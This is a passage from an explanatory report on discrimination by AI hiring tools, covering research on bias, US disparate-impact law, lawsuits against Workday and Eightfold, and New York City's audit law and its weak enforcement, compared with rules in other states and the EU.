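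These figures cover all applicants, so they don't show whether the change helped women or minorities more than others. According to *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring, retention in customer service jobs*, applicants were half as likely to report gender discrimination by the AI interviewer. That measures how applicants felt about the interview, and they could not see how the recruiter later judged it. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical difficulties. Employers should count these separately for people with different accents or speech disabilities.

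Avery and colleagues provide more direct evidence about gender. They first told some applicants for the web developer's job that AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would. The AI message narrowed the gender gap in completed applications, because more women and fewer men finished. In the second part of the study, the professionals who rated the applicants stopped scoring women lower once they could also see the AI tool's scores, even with the names visible. With both parts combined, the share of women at the 90th percentile of the ratings rose by 160%, which would turn a 10% share into 26%.

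These were ratings rather than job offers, in a sector where women may have particular reason to expect human bias. The result still fits the experiments on human review. People move towards the advice they see, so a tool can reduce or increase their bias depending on how fair it is. Avery and colleagues calculated that their tool would have needed to be substantially biased against women to leave fewer of them near the top than human assessment alone did.

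The exploring screener that Li and colleagues built might change hiring more, but they tested it only on past applications.

### Different scores or cutoffs for each group

The most direct way to close a gap is to adjust for it. In the earlier interview example, transcription errors took 2.5 points off every woman's score, so a cutoff of 60 selected 15.9% of men and 10.6% of women. If the employer lowered the cutoff for women to 57.5, it would select 15.9% of women too.

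Using different cutoffs for different groups would probably be illegal in the United States, even to correct a known error. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race norming, in which a public employment service ranked applicants only against others of their own race. The ban applies less clearly to an AI tool's résumé scores than to a written exam, but an employer that uses group cutoffs also risks a disparate treatment claim.

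Discarding the results after seeing them is risky too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few minority candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination against the firefighters who had done well. To discard results for this reason, an employer would need strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact.

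Employers have more freedom to improve a tool for everyone before they use it. In the interview example, the employer could switch to more accurate transcription or have people correct every transcript. It could also drop a question that lowers one group's scores and barely predicts performance, or choose the fairer of two equally accurate models. The edit that Karvonen and Marks tested applies one formula to every applicant, so it is probably easier to defend than separate cutoffs, though it still changes scores and was designed with race and gender in mind.

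Technical corrections are also hard to apply to several traits at once. When Gaudeul and colleagues built their fair model, they first tried standard bias-correction software but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together. They instead removed both traits from the data, and the hiring model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5%. The size of this drop is a rough estimate because the study had data on only 528 people and no separate test set.

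## What does the law require, and do mandated audits work?

US employers are responsible for discrimination by an AI tool under the same laws that cover any other way of choosing staff. Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, although federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing such cases. The most closely watched lawsuit, against the software company Workday, began in 2023, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some tools, but few have done so, and the city has barely enforced the requirement.

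### Who has to prove what

Title VII bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate federal laws ban discrimination based on disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age. Under all three laws, an employer can't escape liability by handing its hiring decisions to someone else.

*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) sets out the usual steps of a disparate-impact case under Title VII. Suppose a call centre's résumé screener advances 600 of 2,000 men (30%) and 330 of 1,500 women (22%). The women must first show that the gap is significant and that a specific practice, here the screener, caused it. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.73. With this many applicants, chance would produce so wide a gap less than once in a million times.

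The employer must then show that the screener serves a legitimate business purpose, perhaps with records showing that higher-scoring workers handled calls better. If it succeeds, the women can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would also meet the employer's needs. A version of the screener that ignored employment gaps and picked equally good workers would probably qualify.

Employers can defend age discrimination cases more easily, because they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Disability law also requires employers to accommodate applicants, and the complaint against Intuit is based partly on that duty.

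Disparate treatment claims require evidence of intent, which is hard to show when the decision comes from software. If a language model scores a résumé lower because of the name on it, the vendor and the employer may not know. The applicant might have to rely on disparate impact instead, but most gaps found in name-swapping audits are too small to violate the four-fifths rule. Bias that these audits can prove may therefore be hard to challenge in court.

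### What changed in federal enforcement

The EEOC used to support this kind of case. It backed the applicants against Workday early on, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The agency later deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

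In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that they punish employers for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them to make decisions by race. As Knappenberger reports, it proposed three changes:

- Courts would presume that a selection method is job-related unless it is irrational or arbitrary.
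- Applicants would have to show that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.
- Any alternative they proposed would have to be equally effective for the employer.

Under the first change, the call centre would no longer need records linking scores to good work. It could instead argue that scoring résumés is a sensible way to find good staff.

In a reply summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders pointed out that the Supreme Court has decided disparate-impact cases for many years without finding a conflict with equal protection. They also criticised the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that no other justice joined. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, so for now it affects who brings cases more than it changes the law. But it draws on a Supreme Court ruling from the same month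 about Alabama's electoral maps, and the Court could extend that ruling's reasoning to employment.

The EEOC is also withdrawing the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Ogletree, another law firm, reports that the agency's timetable projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The withdrawal would not repeal Title VII, so courts would still ask whether a test was job-related. Employers might find compliance harder because they would lose the best-known guide to proving that it was.

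The Federal Trade Commission, which received EPIC's complaint about HireVue, abandoned disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC still sues employers. It filed about 97 substantive lawsuits in the year to September 2026, about as many as the year before, according to the law firm Littler (2026). Its best-known "AI" case would probably survive the change in policy because it involved open disparate treatment. In that case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled in 2023 over software that rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. As Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out, the software only compared dates of birth with a cutoff, which doesn't require AI.

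Private lawsuits and state enforcement remain. Littler says disparate treatment and disparate impact claims are still available under federal and state law. But the EEOC has also proposed ending its requirements that employers keep and report demographic records. Without these records, applicants would find it harder to calculate a selection rate.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which could serve as a proxy for his race, sex and age.

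Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) ruled in July that the case could go ahead, because federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's software. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

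At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that sold a tool it knew rejected graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the rejections to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors couldn't be liable as agents, then apparently nobody would be. This is a good argument for holding vendors liable, but it doesn't settle how much control over a hiring decision a vendor must have to be liable.

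Lin treated Mobley's long run of rejections as enough to suggest a disparity. At that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true, so this was a low bar. The same run would be weak evidence at trial. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be:

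(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04%

That is about 1 in 2,700. But among a million people who each applied 100 times, nearly 400 would have the same bad luck, and people applying for very competitive jobs would have it much more often. To prove a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need rejection rates for whole groups.

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could choose to join. Workday had argued that its tools worked differently for each employer, but Law and the Workplace (2025) reports that Lin found the plaintiffs had adequately alleged one common policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Her decision was preliminary, and Workday could challenge it after the two sides exchanged evidence.

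Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reports, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal on this question could still decide the age claims.

Most of the disputed claims survived another motion to dismiss on 22 June 2026, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The case had four plaintiffs by then. Judge Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Applicants in other states might therefore be able to use California's law against a California vendor.

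Lin also let Jill Hughes continue with her claim that the tools can use medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. She did not decide whether either was true.

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of those people. Employers choose whether to switch the features on, and the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had used a feature and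 nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison between employers could be strong evidence for Workday, but not in this form, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. The data exchanged so far don't allow that test, since Workday itself says they do not include applicants' ages.

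Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that if she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually. Probably few would do so over a single job application. Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if true, this answers only part of the case, because a tool can have a disparate impact without identifying anyone's race or age.

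### Kistler v. Eightfold

On 20 January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, the company behind the Match Score model, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. These claims do not require them to prove bias. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) reports that one of their lawyers is Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. Job applicants suing Eightfold, an AI hiring platform, say it did this when it gathered personal data from online sources and scored each applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". If they are right, Eightfold and its customers had duties similar to those that apply to a background check. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the applicants allege failures in disclosure, authorisation,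 certification and providing a way to dispute errors. Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). The applicants first filed the case in a state court, but Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists it in federal court.

The dispute depends largely on whether an applicant's score counts as a "consumer report". Eightfold could argue that it only helps employers read the applications they receive. That argument would be weaker if, as the plaintiffs allege, Eightfold added information from other sources.

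This approach has a practical advantage over a discrimination claim. The plaintiffs don't need selection rates or a statistical expert, and the law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations. For 50,000 applicants, that would be $5 million to $50 million. But winning might do little to reduce bias. A company could show applicants their files, correct every factual mistake and still use a formula that lowers applicants' scores for employment gaps.

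### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make employers look for bias before anyone sues. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

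The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives a yes or no, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the full sample's median. The law does not require results for age or disability, so an audit could not test most of the claims against Workday.

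The median can hide a large gap at the cutoff the employer actually uses. In the earlier interview example, transcription errors took 2.5 points off every woman's score, and an employer that advanced everyone above 60 had an impact ratio of 0.67. If half the applicants were women, the median would be 48.75, and about 55% of the men and 45% of the women would score above it:

45.0% ÷ 55.0% = 0.82

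The published ratio would look fine, while the employer's real decisions failed the four-fifths rule.

When a group is small, chance alone can give a fair tool a very low ratio. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms but also leaves out the people about whom the least is known.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives an AI score and a recruiter's rating equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. But the recruiter's rating may not be an independent check, because people in the experiments on human review copied moderately biased recommendations almost exactly.

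Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish a bad ratio, but it sets no passing mark and does not require the employer to fix the tool or stop using it. A rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a discrimination case, so an employer with a poor result has a good reason to decide that the law never covered its tool.

### Few audits and little enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check what a job seeker could find on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of automated tools, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

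Some of the 95% that published no audit were presumably within the law because they used no such tool, and others may have decided that the definition did not cover theirs. But if even one in ten employers in the sample used a covered tool, about 39 should have published an audit. Outsiders couldn't tell an employer that was exempt from one that was ignoring the law. The 18 published audits are also a poor guide to how biased the tools are, because employers with good results had the least to lose by publishing.

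The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. In the December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The audit did not establish that any of the tools was biased.

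The agency had particular trouble with enforcement when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, or more than half a million dollars for one violation that lasts a year, but a fine deters little if the city rarely finds violations.

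The city accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections should increase the number of published audits, but they won't change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves or require anyone to act on the results.

### Rules in Illinois, California, Colorado and the EU

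Other governments have mostly imposed duties and liability instead of requiring a published ratio. The table compares the main rules, including New York City's.

| Rule | Main requirement | Beyond hiring | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent audit, published summary, notice | Promotion | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice to workers | Promotion, discipline, dismissal | In force since January 2026 |
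| California, civil rights rules | State discrimination law applies to automated tools; records kept for four years | Promotion, discipline, dismissal | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Notice, access to information, sometimes a right to opt out | Promotion, pay, task allocation, dismissal | Compliance from January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 AI law | "Reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems | Major employment decisions generally | Due at the end of June 2026, as of March 2026 |
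| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Risk management, data checks, human oversight, notice | Promotion, task allocation, monitoring, dismissal | Originally due in August 2026; Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 |

Illinois bans discriminatory effects but doesn't require an audit to look for them. It also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. The law expressly covers dismissal and discipline, so an employee who lost her job because of an activity score would have a clearer claim in Illinois than under Local Law 144.

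California's civil rights rules do not require an audit either, but if a worker sues, whether the employer tested its tool for bias can count for or against the employer. Holland & Hart notes that vendors may count as employers' agents under the state's law, much as Lin held under federal law. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

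California's legislature also tried to regulate dismissal by software. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 7, in October 2025, and its sponsor introduced SB 947 in 2026. Employers should check the current official text before relying on SB 947, Colorado's start date or the EU's deadline for high-risk systems, because legislators have revised or reconsidered all three schemes.

The EU's rules go furthest on managing employees. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if an employer uses it to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. The developer must examine the training data for possible bias, and the employer must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell workers about it. The developer usually checks its own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent audit. The main advantage of the EU check is that it covers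 the whole system, including the data, while the audit under New York's Local Law 144 covers only the ratio calculated from the system's results.

A separate part of the Act bans AI that infers emotions at work from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers applicants as well as employees. For example, a call centre in the EU can't use software to infer anger from employees' voices. The ban doesn't cover software that detects tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion. It also doesn't cover software that analyses only the words in a transcript, though such software may still be high-risk.

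Platform workers have further protection under a 2024 EU directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. But Pa Edrissa Manjang's dispute with Uber Eats in Britain is a reminder that human reviewers can make mistakes too.

### Should governments require audits?

The best argument for a mandate is that applicants can't test a tool themselves. They don't see their scores or anyone else's, and an employer has little reason to disclose bad results. An audit also forces someone to collect data on race and sex, while the Workday plaintiffs still lack similar data on age. Publicity can also help. Face-analysis companies made large improvements after auditors named them, though this may have been only part of the reason.

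Mandates can also give false reassurance. An employer whose tool passes a narrow test may advertise it as fair, although the published ratio does not show whether the tool treats matched applicants equally or predicts good work. A fixed target could also tempt employers to adjust results by race or sex, which US law largely forbids. The Office of Legal Counsel's worry about pressure to make race-based decisions is therefore partly justified, but it is a better argument against a pass mark than against a law like Local Law 144, which requires measurement without setting one.

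Another objection to mandated audits is cost. A small employer may pay for an audit of a few dozen applicants and learn almost nothing. A better rule would require vendors to test their tools across many customers, with results for each type of job, and would require only large employers to check their own hiring.

New York's experience with Local Law 144 is good evidence that a mandate fails when employers choose whether it applies to them and officials can't see who uses a tool. It is much weaker evidence about audits themselves, because there were only 18 published audits among 391 employers. Nobody has shown that the law reduced bias, and with so few audits, any effect would be hard to detect.

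A stronger law would cover any tool that scores or ranks candidates, however much weight the employer says it gives the score. Employers would register the tools they use so that inspectors could identify missing audits. Each audit would use the employer's actual cutoff score and include a paired test. If the result was poor, the employer would have to explain why the tool was job-related or change it, which is roughly what a court would require.
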